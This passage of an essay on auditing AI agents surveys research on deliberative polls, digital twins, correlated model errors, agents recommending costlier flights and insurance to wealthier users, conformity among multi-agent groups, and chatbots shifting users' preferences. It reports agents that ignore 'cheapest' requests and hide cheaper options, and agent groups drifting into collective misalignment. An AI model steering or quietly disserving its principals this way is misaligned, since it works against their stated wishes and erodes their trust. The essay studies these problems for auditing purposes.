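The organisers draw a representative random sample of the population and ask its members what they think of a list of proposals. Participants then read a briefing with arguments for and against, which outside reviewers have checked for balance. They discuss the proposals in small moderated groups and question experts who disagree. At the end they answer the same questions again.

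*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a poll about AI chatbots that the lab ran with Meta in 2023. The poll covered 1,545 people in four countries. Participants worked through 38 proposals, alternating between small groups and sessions with experts. An AI-assisted video platform moderated the 166 groups, according to *Science and Technology* by Stanford CDDRL, the research centre that houses the lab.

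A control group answers both questionnaires but gets no briefing and has no discussion. Suppose support for a proposal rises from 50% to 62% among participants and from 50% to 55% in the control group over the same weeks. Something other than the deliberation, such as the news, probably explains 5 points of the participants' 12-point rise, leaving 7 for the deliberation.

Small groups make such differences hard to measure. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll that compared 202 participants from across the United States with 273 controls, and 52 participants from Colorado with 67 controls. Comparing only the final answers would give a margin of error of about 9 percentage points for the national groups and 18 for Colorado. Comparing each person's first and final answers usually narrows the margin, because most people's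 opinions are fairly stable.

In America in One Room, one of the best-known Deliberative Polls, 523 Americans met in 2019 to discuss proposals on taxes, benefits and other national issues, such as giving every adult $1,000 a month. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) reanalysed data from this poll and three later ones. Across the proposals they studied, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans was 0.31 points smaller after deliberation, on a scale from 0 to 10 (p = 0.02). That figure doesn't subtract any change in a control group, so some of the narrowing might have happened without deliberation.

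Opinion sometimes hardly moves during deliberation. In 2017, a South Korean panel considered whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) report in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* that, among participants who took a side, support for resuming construction was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after they had studied the issue and 59.2% after a three-day discussion. These percentages exclude undecided participants, so they don't show how many people made up their minds along the way.

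### What a panel said about AI agents

In November 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a Deliberative Poll on AI agents with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The lab's *People Shaping AI* says that 503 people from the United States and India took part online. Universities and non-profit organisations vetted the briefing, and some of the reviewers also answered participants' questions as experts.

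The main questions were how people should use agents and where agents would be most valuable. Participants favoured them for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the agent to get final approval before completing an action. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that people in both countries wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them about it rather than guessing from their location or language.

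Both accounts describe these findings in words, without giving percentages from before and after deliberation or a comparison with a control group. Readers therefore can't tell whether the discussion made people more open to agents or whether they arrived with the same conditions in mind. An auditor would need those numbers for each country separately. If half the participants came from each country, a percentage for one country would have a margin of error of about 6 points.

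### Turning an answer into a test

The finding about final approval is the easiest to test. An auditor could open accounts with the default settings, give the agents some high-risk tasks, such as moving savings or paying a disputed medical bill, and some low-risk ones, such as sorting receipts, and count how often they asked for approval before completing each kind. An agent that asked every time would pass on the high-risk tasks but fail on the low-risk ones.

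She would also need a number to compare the agents with. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports an ordinary survey in which about eight in ten people preferred agents that ask before acting in high-stakes situations, even if asking makes them slower.

If 80% of a panel want their agent to ask, that supports asking as a default, but each agent still has to find out what its own principal wants. Asking a random 80% of principals would match the survey figure but serve people worse than asking everyone. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 principals want their agent to ask. Agents would do what the principal wants in 800 cases if they asked everyone, but in only 680 if they asked a random 80% (640 who want to be asked and are, and 40 who don't and aren't). The auditor could check whether agents respond to their own principal's preference by varying the stated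 preference across her test accounts.

The finding about culture suggests a different test, using two accounts that are identical except that one is in Delhi and the other in Denver. Both tell the agent to order food for a family party. If the agent orders only vegetarian dishes for the Delhi account without asking, it has made the kind of guess the panel didn't want.

Neither the lab nor Meta describes a test like this in its account of the forum. Hewitt and colleagues used Deliberative Polls to test how chatbots influence opinions, not what agents do. They had 4,088 Americans rate proposals from the earlier polls, talk to one of six chatbots, and rate the proposals again. Three-quarters discussed the proposals with the chatbot, and the rest discussed travel.

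Among people who discussed the proposals, average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as it had in the polls (p = 0.02 for political questions and 0.01 for questions about AI chatbots). People who discussed travel showed no sign of this shift. The chatbots didn't reproduce the narrowing of the gap between Democrats and Republicans, as the gap changed by only +0.03 points (p = 0.71). The same approach could let an auditor see whether agents' decisions are closer to what people want before or after deliberation.

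### Whether a panel is a fair standard

Most people will never spend days discussing AI agents, so a panel's final answers describe, by design, a better-informed public than the one that uses the agents. But a company might claim that unhappy customers would agree with its agent if they knew more. The organisers can test that claim because they have the panel's answers from before and after the discussion. If agents' decisions match neither set, people's lack of information doesn't explain the gap. In the Korean poll, it would have made little difference which set an auditor used.

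The people who write the briefing can influence the result. Hewitt and colleagues concede that experts have to choose what goes into it and that nobody can do this from a completely neutral position. A control group that reads no briefing doesn't solve the problem, because either a slanted briefing or a fair one could make the panel differ from it. A better check would be to give random halves of the panel briefings by different authors and compare their final answers. The Korean poll used a less conclusive check, surveying people between the study stage and the discussion. Neither stage moved the result by more than 2.3 points, but a slanted briefing could also have stopped opinion from moving.

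The choice of questions also matters. The companies behind the 2025 forum build or use AI agents. If they helped set the agenda, they could have left out subjects they preferred to avoid, such as whether a shopping agent should take a commission from the shop. Vetting the answers to the remaining questions for balance would not fix this.

Panels are also slow. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes an October 2024 forum that had already asked how agents should interact with users, so the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab has returned to the subject about once a year. Meta launched Muse ten months after the 2025 forum. Some opinions go out of date faster than others. Hewitt and colleagues left immigration out of their benchmark because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll, but opinions on whether an agent should ask before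 spending someone's money may be more stable. The lab hopes its results will give companies "durable steers", and it could test how durable they are by putting the same questions to a new panel.

One advantage of an old panel is that Muse can't have influenced what people said about agents in November 2025, because it didn't exist yet. Their answers could be a useful record of what people wanted before they used Muse, as long as someone kept the exact questions and individual responses.

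A bigger limitation is that panels give general answers. "Ask before high-risk financial actions" doesn't settle whether buying a $600 laptop is high-risk, and a company could choose whichever reading its agents satisfy. The organisers could have participants judge real decisions, with the names removed. If each of 503 people judged 10 decisions from a set of 50, each decision would receive about 100 judgements, enough for a margin of error of about 10 points. With 500 decisions, each would receive only about 10 judgements. Panels can therefore examine a small number of typical or disputed cases, but not the daily work of millions of agents.

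Even then, the panel would judge decisions agents made for other people. A random sample of the public may want more control than people who chose to use an agent, and no panel can know whether a particular user needed, for example, a quiet washing machine.

### A model that answers for one person

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that helped to vet the 2025 briefing, has proposed giving each person a "representative agent". It would hold a detailed model of her preferences, goals and values, and continually check whether her other agents were acting in her interests. It could also represent her in politics. If a state planned to phase out petrol cars, the agent could estimate what the plan would cost her and how much she would benefit from cleaner air. Legislators could then learn under what conditions people would accept the plan.

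Such a judge could review every purchase as it happened, which neither a survey nor a panel can do. But it is useful only if it judges as she would. The project's aims are to measure this accuracy, search for gaps in the agent's knowledge of her, and apply a "Volitional Turing Test", which the agent passes if she can't tell its choices from her own. That test may be too easy, since people can be confident in an agent whose answers to new questions differ from theirs, as Fell's participants were.

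The project plans to first test whether models can predict how demographic groups answered its surveys in 70 countries and how their answers change after deliberation. The proposal gives no results, but other researchers have tested models of individual people, which they call digital twins.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran the most demanding of these tests. Their participants were Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and background. The researchers gave each person's answers to a language model, mainly GPT-4.1, to create a digital twin of that person. They invited the participants back for 19 new studies, on subjects from politics to luxury goods, and asked the twins the same questions.

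They measured accuracy by dividing the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's by the length of the scale, then subtracting the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. They also calculated the correlation across people, which shows whether the twins of people who gave higher answers gave higher answers too.

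| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only slightly better than the 0.734 scored by a model given no information about the person, while random answers score 0.629. Giving the model the full set of answers improved its accuracy by only 0.002 over giving it demographic facts, an insignificant difference (p = 0.37). The answers did help it distinguish between people, but a correlation of 0.197 explains only about 4% of the variation between them.

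The twins were not much better at estimating averages. On a typical question, their average differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is roughly the error to expect from asking ten randomly chosen people.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues sort the twins' errors into five kinds. The twins' answers varied less than real people's on 154 of the 164 measures, and were closer to the model's default than to the answers of the people they represented. The twins also relied on stereotypes. A twin given all of a person's answers usually responded much like one given only her demographic facts.

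Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, or moderate political views. If a company used twins to check its agents, the check would work worst for people who may already have the least influence over the company.

The twins also had ideological biases, including one in favour of technology. They were more accepting than their humans of algorithms in hiring, found targeted online advertising less intrusive, and rated ideas as less creative because humans had produced them. This bias is a particular problem when auditing agents, because if an agent shares a woman's browsing history with a shop to get a discount, her twin may object less than she would.

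Finally, the twins' answers were too rational and too well informed, and tended to be perfect on questions with a correct answer. Answers that reflect knowledge of every surcharge might suggest that a twin's principal had knowingly accepted a fee she had never heard of.

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, got better results with twins of 500 people from a long-running German survey, tested on 183 held-back questions. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation was 0.590, three times the correlation in Peng's study. The held-back questions came from the same survey as the information about each person, whereas Peng's participants faced new studies, which may explain much of the difference.

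Kinzinger and Hartmann also describe twins that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. On a standard social survey, these twins scored 0.83, compared with 0.74 for models given only demographic facts. A score of 1 would mean that a twin matched a person's answers as closely as the person did when asked again two weeks later. In economic games, the twins scored only 0.66. Detailed information about a person can help, but results have been weaker for decisions that involve money or unfamiliar choices, which agents often face.

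### When the benchmark makes the same mistakes

Jang and colleagues found that language models shared an error when simulating the Korean panel on the two reactors. They created 498 agents from real participants' survey records, using age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents stated their opinions, read summaries of both sides and debated in groups of six. Jang and colleagues repeated this with six models, including two versions of GPT-6. The table shows the share who wanted to resume construction, with an average calculated from their figures.

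| Stage | Real panel | Lowest and highest model | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before information | 57.0% | 28.7% and 89.0% | 54.8% |
| After information | 59.3% | 34.0% and 63.3% | 45.5% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 30.6% and 49.1% | 41.5% |

At first, some models' estimates were much too high and others much too low, so their average happened to be close to the truth. After the discussion, all six estimates were too low. Every model predicted that the panel would stop construction, but the panel had recommended resuming it. An auditor who took agreement between six models from several companies as confirmation would have been confident in the wrong result.

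The discussion contributed surprisingly little to this. When agents couldn't see what the others wrote, the final shares differed by at most 9 points from those in the debates. Agents were also less likely to change sides when Jang and colleagues attributed an argument to another participant than when they gave no source. When they told an agent the argument was its own, it changed sides at least 81% of the time.

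The agents had only five facts about each person, and short summaries in place of days of study and expert sessions, so more detailed simulations might do better. But the models were recent, so the errors aren't simply due to outdated systems. The errors also occurred even though the models could name the panel's real decision when asked directly.

For an audit, whether two systems make the same errors can matter more than how many each makes. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 choices between two options and gets 200 wrong. A twin judges the same choices and is also right 80% of the time. If its errors are independent of the agent's, it will miss 40 of the agent's 200 mistakes and catch the other 160. It will also disagree with 160 of the agent's 800 correct choices, so the two will agree on 680 of the 1,000.

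Now suppose the twin runs on a similar model and makes the same mistake in 150 of those 200 cases. It is wrong about only 50 of the agent's good choices, so its accuracy is still 80%. But it catches just 50 of the agent's mistakes, and the two agree on 900 choices. The agent therefore appears to be 90% accurate, and the audit looks more reassuring because the twin misses more of the agent's mistakes.

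If the errors are independent, an auditor can correct for them. With an agent that is right with probability *a* and a benchmark that is right with probability *b*, the expected rate of agreement is

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

With 68% agreement and *b* = 0.8, this gives the correct answer, *a* = 0.8. With 90% agreement, it gives 117%, which is impossible, so she could at least tell that the errors overlap. But if they overlapped less, the figure could be believable and still too high.

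Human panels also make mistakes, and a misleading briefing can push all the members the same way. But there is less reason to expect their mistakes to coincide with an agent's, as long as the organisers don't let a similar model write the briefing or summarise the discussion. To find out how far a simulated respondent's errors overlap with an agent's, an auditor has to ask real principals about some of the same decisions before they see what either system chose. AI judgements can then save work on the remaining decisions, if the auditor uses the human answers to correct them.

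## Errors that many agents share: wealth-based recommendations and conformity

Errors in a large group cancel out only if they are independent. Suppose 10,000 agents each estimate what their principal would pay for a hotel room, and a typical error is $10 in either direction. If *s* is the standard deviation of one agent's error, *N* is the number of agents and *r* is the correlation between any two agents' errors, the variance of the average error is

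*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*)

The formula comes from the variance of the summed errors, which is made up of *N* variances of *s*² and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of *rs*². Dividing this total by *N*² gives the variance of the average. With *s* = 10 and *r* = 0, the standard deviation of the average is $0.10. With *r* = 0.1 it is about $3.20, and adding a million agents would hardly reduce it, because it can't fall below *s*√*r*. The average error of the 10,000 agents then varies about as much as that of ten independent agents.

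Correlated errors can still be too high one week and too low another, so they tend to cancel out if an auditor averages over a long enough period. But averaging doesn't remove a common bias. If every agent overestimates by $5, the average is $5 too high no matter how many agents or weeks the auditor includes.

The correlation between language models' errors may be much higher than 0.1. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 20 models' ratings of how well résumés fitted job descriptions with human ratings. The errors of two typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. On multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers, two models that both failed picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random guessing would give 33%. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

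The 0.65 correlation is probably too high, because a human rater's mistake counts as an error by every model. If the raters' mistakes varied as much as the models', models with independent errors would still show a correlation of 0.5. The multiple-choice result doesn't depend on raters in this way, and models also shared errors on a legal benchmark. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

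Models agree less about which product to buy. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that different models produced very different market shares from the same set of products. A bias toward one brand might therefore affect only one AI company's customers, but if there are 10 million of them, the effect will still be visible in the brand's sales.

### Thirty-two people with the same name

A bias can also depend on who the principal is. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents recommend more expensive options to wealthier people, using 13 models and 325,000 trials. They invented 32 people, all named Alex, who differed in finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each attribute had two levels and every combination appeared once, so the 16 wealthy people had the same mix of jobs, illnesses and neighbourhoods as the 16 poor ones.

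All 32 people made identical requests for a flight from Denver to Chicago, a health insurance plan, or a PhD programme in computer science. For each request, the agent searched a fixed list of 200 options and recommended five. The gap is the average price of the recommendations to wealthy people minus the average for poor people. The table shows this gap for four of the models when the agents could look up a person's whole profile.

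| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | PhD programmes, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 | $3,827 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |

Eight of the 13 models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier people. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps for flights and insurance, and Qwen3.5-35B had the largest for PhD programmes. (These are the largest reliable figures. Priyanshu and colleagues left out five combinations of model and product, all involving Gemini models, because the agents too often recommended options that weren't on the list.)

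To test whether such gaps could be due to chance, the researchers paired each wealthy person with the poor person who matched on the other four attributes. If wealth made no difference, each of the 16 price differences would be equally likely to be positive or negative. All 16 would then have the same sign only about once in 33,000 tries, so even a small matched panel can give a clear answer.

The researchers also gave agents the same requests with no information about the person. Compared with this baseline, personal data raised the average recommended fare by $85 for wealthy people and lowered it by $51 for poor people, a gap of $136. If an agent served equal numbers of each group, the average fare would rise by just $17, so an auditor who tracked only average spending would miss most of the change.

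### Asking for the cheapest flight

When people asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to the wealthy and $128 to the poor, a gap of $208. The gap was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. The table combines four kinds of request, including one for the most comfortable option, so most of Opus's large gap there must come from people who had not asked for the lowest price.

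Setting a $200 limit reduced the gap more than asking for the "cheapest" flight did. With the limit, the gap almost disappeared for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the agents interpret "cheapest" relative to their estimate of what a person can comfortably afford. The agents rarely mentioned that a cheaper flight was available.

Even so, the average price of an agent's five recommendations can differ from what users pay. An agent could list a $91 flight first and add four expensive alternatives, and the average would be high even if every user bought the $91 flight.

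### Which restrictions on data helped

Hiding the financial part of the profile reduced the flight gaps to between −$11 and $17. Hiding health, life events or neighbourhood left most of the gap. Hiding the person's job increased the flight gap in 12 of the 13 models and raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month. The researchers think the agents then gave more weight to the remaining financial information.

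Hiding finances was almost certain to work in this design, because without that field each wealthy person's profile is essentially the same as their poor counterpart's, and an agent has no basis for treating them differently. Real executives tend to be richer than hourly workers, though, so an agent that can't see someone's savings could judge by their job or postcode instead. An auditor could test for this by hiding the finances and comparing how agents treat executives and hourly workers.

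Some trials replaced the profile with an inbox of ten emails, two for each attribute. Rich and poor people received emails with the same subject lines but different contents. An email about a tax filing, for example, mentioned either $847,000 in capital gains or $31,400 in wages. Agents that saw only the subject lines showed no significant gap. When agents saw the full emails, the flight gap averaged about a third of what it was with the profile.

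Limiting how many emails the agents could open sometimes widened the gap. Opus had a flight gap of $59 when it could open all ten emails and $248 when it could open only two. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap also grew, and it opened both financial emails in 97% of the trials with a two-email limit. A privacy setting that limits how much an agent reads may therefore do little good if the agent chooses what to read.

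People do give agents this kind of access. The public-radio report *AI agents can save you money* points out that Muse could find Bob Lindsey's refund only because he had given it access to his inbox. But a real inbox holds thousands of messages, and few of them reveal someone's wealth so directly.

### Why one user sees nothing odd

A surgeon might tell her agent that she has a meeting in Chicago. The agent recommends five flights, most of them direct and some in business class, and gives a sensible reason for each. She picks one at $340 and enjoys the trip. Like the owner of the folding bike in Project Deal, she would sincerely endorse the result, because she can't see that a hospital porter who typed the same words got flights at $200. Neither recommendation is clearly a mistake, so even an expert who examined each trip separately might find nothing wrong.

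Records of what data an agent accessed would not show how much wealth affected its recommendations either. GPT-5-nano looked up people's finances in 87% of trials but had a flight gap of only $13, while Qwen3.5-9B looked them up in 95% and had a gap of $138. A second opinion from another company's agent might not help the surgeon, because models from different companies tended to recommend expensive options to the same people. Correlations between the GPT, Gemini and Qwen models across the invented people ranged from 0.74 to 0.95.

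It takes a comparison of matched profiles to show the pattern. An auditor of live agents would create pairs of accounts that differ in one attribute, send the same request from both at the same moment (since real fares change), and compare the results. If the published effect sizes describe single trials, GPT-5.5's recommended fares had a standard deviation of about $236. An 80% chance of detecting its $92 gap would then require about

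*n* = (2.8 × √2 × 236 / 92)² ≈ 103

pairs. For Opus's $198 gap, 16 would be enough.

A gap doesn't prove that anyone is worse off. The study doesn't measure welfare, since the people were invented and nobody flew, and wealthy travellers may well prefer a better seat. Priyanshu and colleagues accept this for open requests and argue that only the requests for the cheapest option show agents acting against their principals' wishes. An auditor could settle more cases by showing real wealthy travellers both lists, without saying which was for whom, and asking which they would rather receive.

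The study also used single requests, fixed lists of options and two sharply different levels of wealth. The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* notes that the paper has not been peer-reviewed, and reports that OpenAI said the version tested differs from its consumer shopping product.

Another team found a similar pattern with sponsored products. In *As chatbots serve ads*, the Princeton researcher Ryan Liu tells the interviewer, Yashee, about comparing requests that revealed a high or a low income. In one setting, Gemini 3 Pro recommended an expensive sponsored product to 74% of high-income users and 27% of low-income users. In a few other cases, low-income users got the recommendation more often, so an auditor shouldn't assume which group will do worse.

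Matched profiles can't reveal a bias that affects everyone equally. If an agent steers rich and poor users equally towards a sponsor's hotel, comparing their recommendations will show no difference. The auditor can test for this kind of bias by keeping the user the same and changing the product, for example by moving the sponsor's label from one hotel to another.

### Fifty copies of one model

Agents can also share an error because they copy one another. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of 50 agents that all used the same model. Each agent held one of two opposing opinions. At every step, the researchers picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the other 49 agents' opinions, and asked it to choose which opinion to support. The agents had no memory and didn't see their own previous opinions.

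The result could depend on the starting split. In one case, Gemma 3 27B agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started 25 to 25 always moved towards self-identification. When only 15 agents started on that side, some runs ended with nearly everyone for it and others with nearly everyone against it. When only five did, almost every run ended against it. But when the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the group moved to renewable energy from every starting split.

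Two numbers explain the difference. Let *m* be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion is close to

*P* = ½[1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number *β* measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and *h* measures its lean towards the first opinion.

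When *β* = 2 and only five of 50 agents hold the first opinion, *m* = −0.8. If agents lean weakly toward that opinion (*h* = 0.1), the next agent chooses it about 6% of the time, which is less than its current 10% share, so the minority shrinks. With a stronger lean (*h* = 0.4), the probability rises to 17%, and the minority grows until it takes over. At this value of *β*, a group can stay stuck on the opinion its members lean against only if *h* is below about 0.27.

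De Marzo and colleagues fitted these two numbers for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. Groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a Gemini model and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. Larger models tended to follow the majority more strongly. Rewording the prompt changed the numbers somewhat, so a group might get stuck on a pair with one wording but not with another.

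Temporarily adding agents with a fixed position can have a lasting effect on a group. The researchers added 35 agents that always supported biological sex classification, then removed them, and the original 50 stayed on that side. An auditor who examined the group afterwards would find no trace of the 35. On the energy question, even 225 agents with a fixed position failed to change the group permanently.

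### The same agents alone and together

De Marzo and colleagues conclude that agents that are well aligned individually can become misaligned as a group. But their baseline was the behavior of a group that started evenly split, rather than the answers of agents that saw no other opinions, and even an evenly divided list of opinions could influence an agent.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) made the more direct comparison in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. In each round of a game, two agents picked at random each chose one of two words and scored points if the words matched. An agent remembered its recent rounds but knew nothing about the rest of the group. Its first choice, before it had any memories, showed its individual preference. The researchers then ran groups of 24 agents a thousand times to see which word each group settled on.

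The groups sometimes strengthened the preference that single agents had. They sometimes developed a strong preference when single agents had none, as *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) had already found. In other cases they reversed the preference. For example, single agents based on Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". With the words "her" and "his", individual agents from all four models behaved almost identically, yet groups based on two of the models settled on "her" and groups based on the other two on "his", which no test of single agents could have predicted.

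The result also became more predictable as groups grew, until every run that reached agreement settled on the same word. That took only two agents for one combination of model and words, and about 10,000 for another. A test with 24 agents can therefore produce a different outcome from a market with a million.

### Agents with different principals

None of these agents represented anyone. A personal agent has instructions, which should act like a strong lean that differs between principals. The formula can show how much this might help, but nobody has measured its inputs for personal agents.

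Suppose 60% of principals want product A and 40% want product B. Each agent follows its instructions 88% of the time when the other agents are evenly divided (*β* = 2, with a lean of 0.5 towards whatever its principal wants). About 58% of the agents would choose A, close to the 60% of principals who want it. But if the agents repeatedly see one another's choices and reconsider, the share choosing A rises to 91%, and 78% of the people who wanted B get A. If the lean is four times as strong, the share stays at 60%. An auditor therefore needs to know how firmly agents stick to their instructions when most other agents choose differently.

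Simulations may exaggerate how much agents conform to the majority. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), in a version updated in September 2026, reviews 576 simulations of societies of language models and finds that 91% break at least one of six rules for sound design. Two of its criticisms apply to De Marzo's study. Identical copies of a model may agree because they are identical, and reading a list of opinions isn't the same as interacting. In a redesigned version of an earlier herding experiment, agents had to work out what the others thought from a conversation. Herding became much weaker and disappeared in some set-ups.

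However, that review is about whether simulations resemble human societies. Although identical copies are a poor model of a human crowd, they are a fairly good model of the agents used by a million customers of one AI company. Shopping sites also show lists of opinions, as ratings and bestseller labels. Lee and colleagues expect agents to respond to other agents' reviews, and note that a platform aware of this could display such reviews to increase sales.

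Evidence on conformity from a live platform is mixed. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) studied Moltbook, a social network with more than two million AI agents. Agents' posts did not become more similar to the posts they had commented on, and upvotes had no detectable effect on what they wrote about. But *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents on the same site for a month, found that they adopted the norms of their communities, posted more after receiving many upvotes, and moved further from their declared personas the more they interacted. Both could be right, since an agent can pick up a community's habits without adopting the views in any particular post. Neither study looked at decisions agents made for a principal.

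### Matching the test to the fault

Matched profiles are the right test for a bias that depends on who the principal is. But they test one agent at a time, so they miss anything that arises only when agents influence one another. To find those effects, an auditor should give the same agents the same instructions twice, once working alone and once able to see what the others choose. She should repeat the group runs from different starting points, because a single run might have ended differently. A bias that is equally strong in both conditions will cancel out, so this comparison will miss it.

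On a live platform, the auditor would need to hide reviews across whole markets, such as all hotel bookings in randomly chosen cities, and compare the results with those from cities where agents could still see reviews. Hiding reviews from a random half of the agents would not be enough, because the other half would still copy one another and their choices would affect prices and stock for everyone.

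She can also combine the two tests. Suppose matched rich and poor profiles get fares $100 apart when their agents work alone and $160 apart when the agents can read one another's reviews. The agents' own bias accounts for $100 and their interaction for the other $60. Removing the reviews would eliminate the $60, but the company would have to change the model or the data it sees to reduce the $100. If the gap were zero for agents working alone and $60 in the group, the rich would still pay more even though every agent would pass an individual inspection.

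## Preferences changed by the AI itself: a month-long experiment

Comparing outcomes with preferences is less informative if the agents have changed the preferences. Suppose a man who likes cooking hands his food shopping to an agent, which keeps ordering ready meals because they are easy to schedule. A year later he has got used to them and would choose them himself. The agent's orders now match his preferences better than they did in the first month, but they are not what he wanted when he signed up.

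Good experimental evidence that AI use can shift preferences comes from a different setting, in which people were looking for someone to talk to.

### Five minutes with a stranger or a chatbot

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one or the other, regardless of their preference, for a five-minute text conversation, and told them which they had. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in another. The analysis of the conversations covered 944 people.

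Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose one next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The group sizes suggest that this gap arose mainly because people moved away from AI after talking to a human, rather than towards it after talking to an AI. Before the conversation, about 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group had chosen AI, so the share rose by about 2 points in the AI group and fell by about 17 in the human group. These changes within each group are less reliable than the difference between groups, because the later question described the human as a "stranger" rather than another participant.

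Among people who had first chosen a human, those given an AI instead were also more likely to choose AI the next time. They did not find it more empathetic or enjoyable than others found the human partners, but their opinion of how much support an AI could offer rose to the level where people who chose AI had started. An auditor therefore can't assume that a preference shift will show up as unusually happy users.

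### Twenty-eight days with ChatGPT

Shi and colleagues ran the longer experiment with OpenAI. They enrolled 2,539 people and asked them to talk to ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to receive daily prompts on personal topics, receive daily prompts on non-personal topics, or talk about anything. They also randomly assigned people to use text or one of two voices.

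On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose for "venting/talking about personal issues". They could pick a chatbot, a human online, a human in person or no preference, and could give more than one answer. The analysis covered 981 people, or 39% of those enrolled. Most of the others had dropped out, missed surveys or used the chatbot too little.

Across all groups, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. That is about 64 more people choosing AI and 55 fewer choosing a human. Nearly all of the change came from two of the groups:

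| Type of conversation | Chose AI, day 1 to day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 to day 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | 82.6% to 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% to 34.4% | 80.5% to 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% to 19.0% | 83.1% to 81.6% |

Compared with the non-personal group, the odds of choosing AI at the end were three times as high in the personal group (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 4.4) and 2.25 times as high in the open-ended group, after adjusting for people's first answers and whether they used text or voice. Only about 10% of the open-ended conversations were mainly about emotional support, compared with 43% of the personal ones, so people may start to prefer a chatbot even if they don't use it mostly for support.

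The rise must have come from people who had not chosen AI on day 1. They made up 68.4% of the personal group. At least 11.6% of the group switched to AI, or about one in six of those who had not chosen it, and more if some people switched away from AI. Many of those who switched to AI may still have wanted to talk to humans as well, since they could choose both.

The groups already differed on day 1, when 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the non-personal group chose AI. If each group had about 327 people, chance would rarely produce a gap this large. The gap may have arisen because people who disliked discussing personal matters with a chatbot dropped out when they had to do it every day. Adjusting for first answers helps, but those who stayed may also have been more likely to warm to the AI, which would make the effect look too large.

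The experiment also had no group without AI, so it can show that personal conversations shifted preferences 12.8 points more than non-personal ones did, but not what would have happened to people who used no chatbot. All participants reported what they would choose, not whom they actually turned to.

### From company to delegated decisions

The experiment found a shift in people's preference for the AI itself as someone to talk to. A shopping or voting agent might instead change which products or policies people want. The non-personal group showed no shift, but the question they were asked concerned personal issues. A month of product recommendations could have changed their taste in products without changing their answer.

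*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a randomised experiment that is closer to voting, in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy issues. The participants read the model's suggestions as they wrote, but someone who delegates a vote to an agent may see no arguments. The agent then has less chance to persuade her, though she will still live with the result and may get used to it.

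A direct test would be to give a shopping agent to a random half of 1,000 people for several months. Before and after, everyone would choose between the same pairs of products, with no mention of what any agent had bought.

### Systems that gain by changing their users

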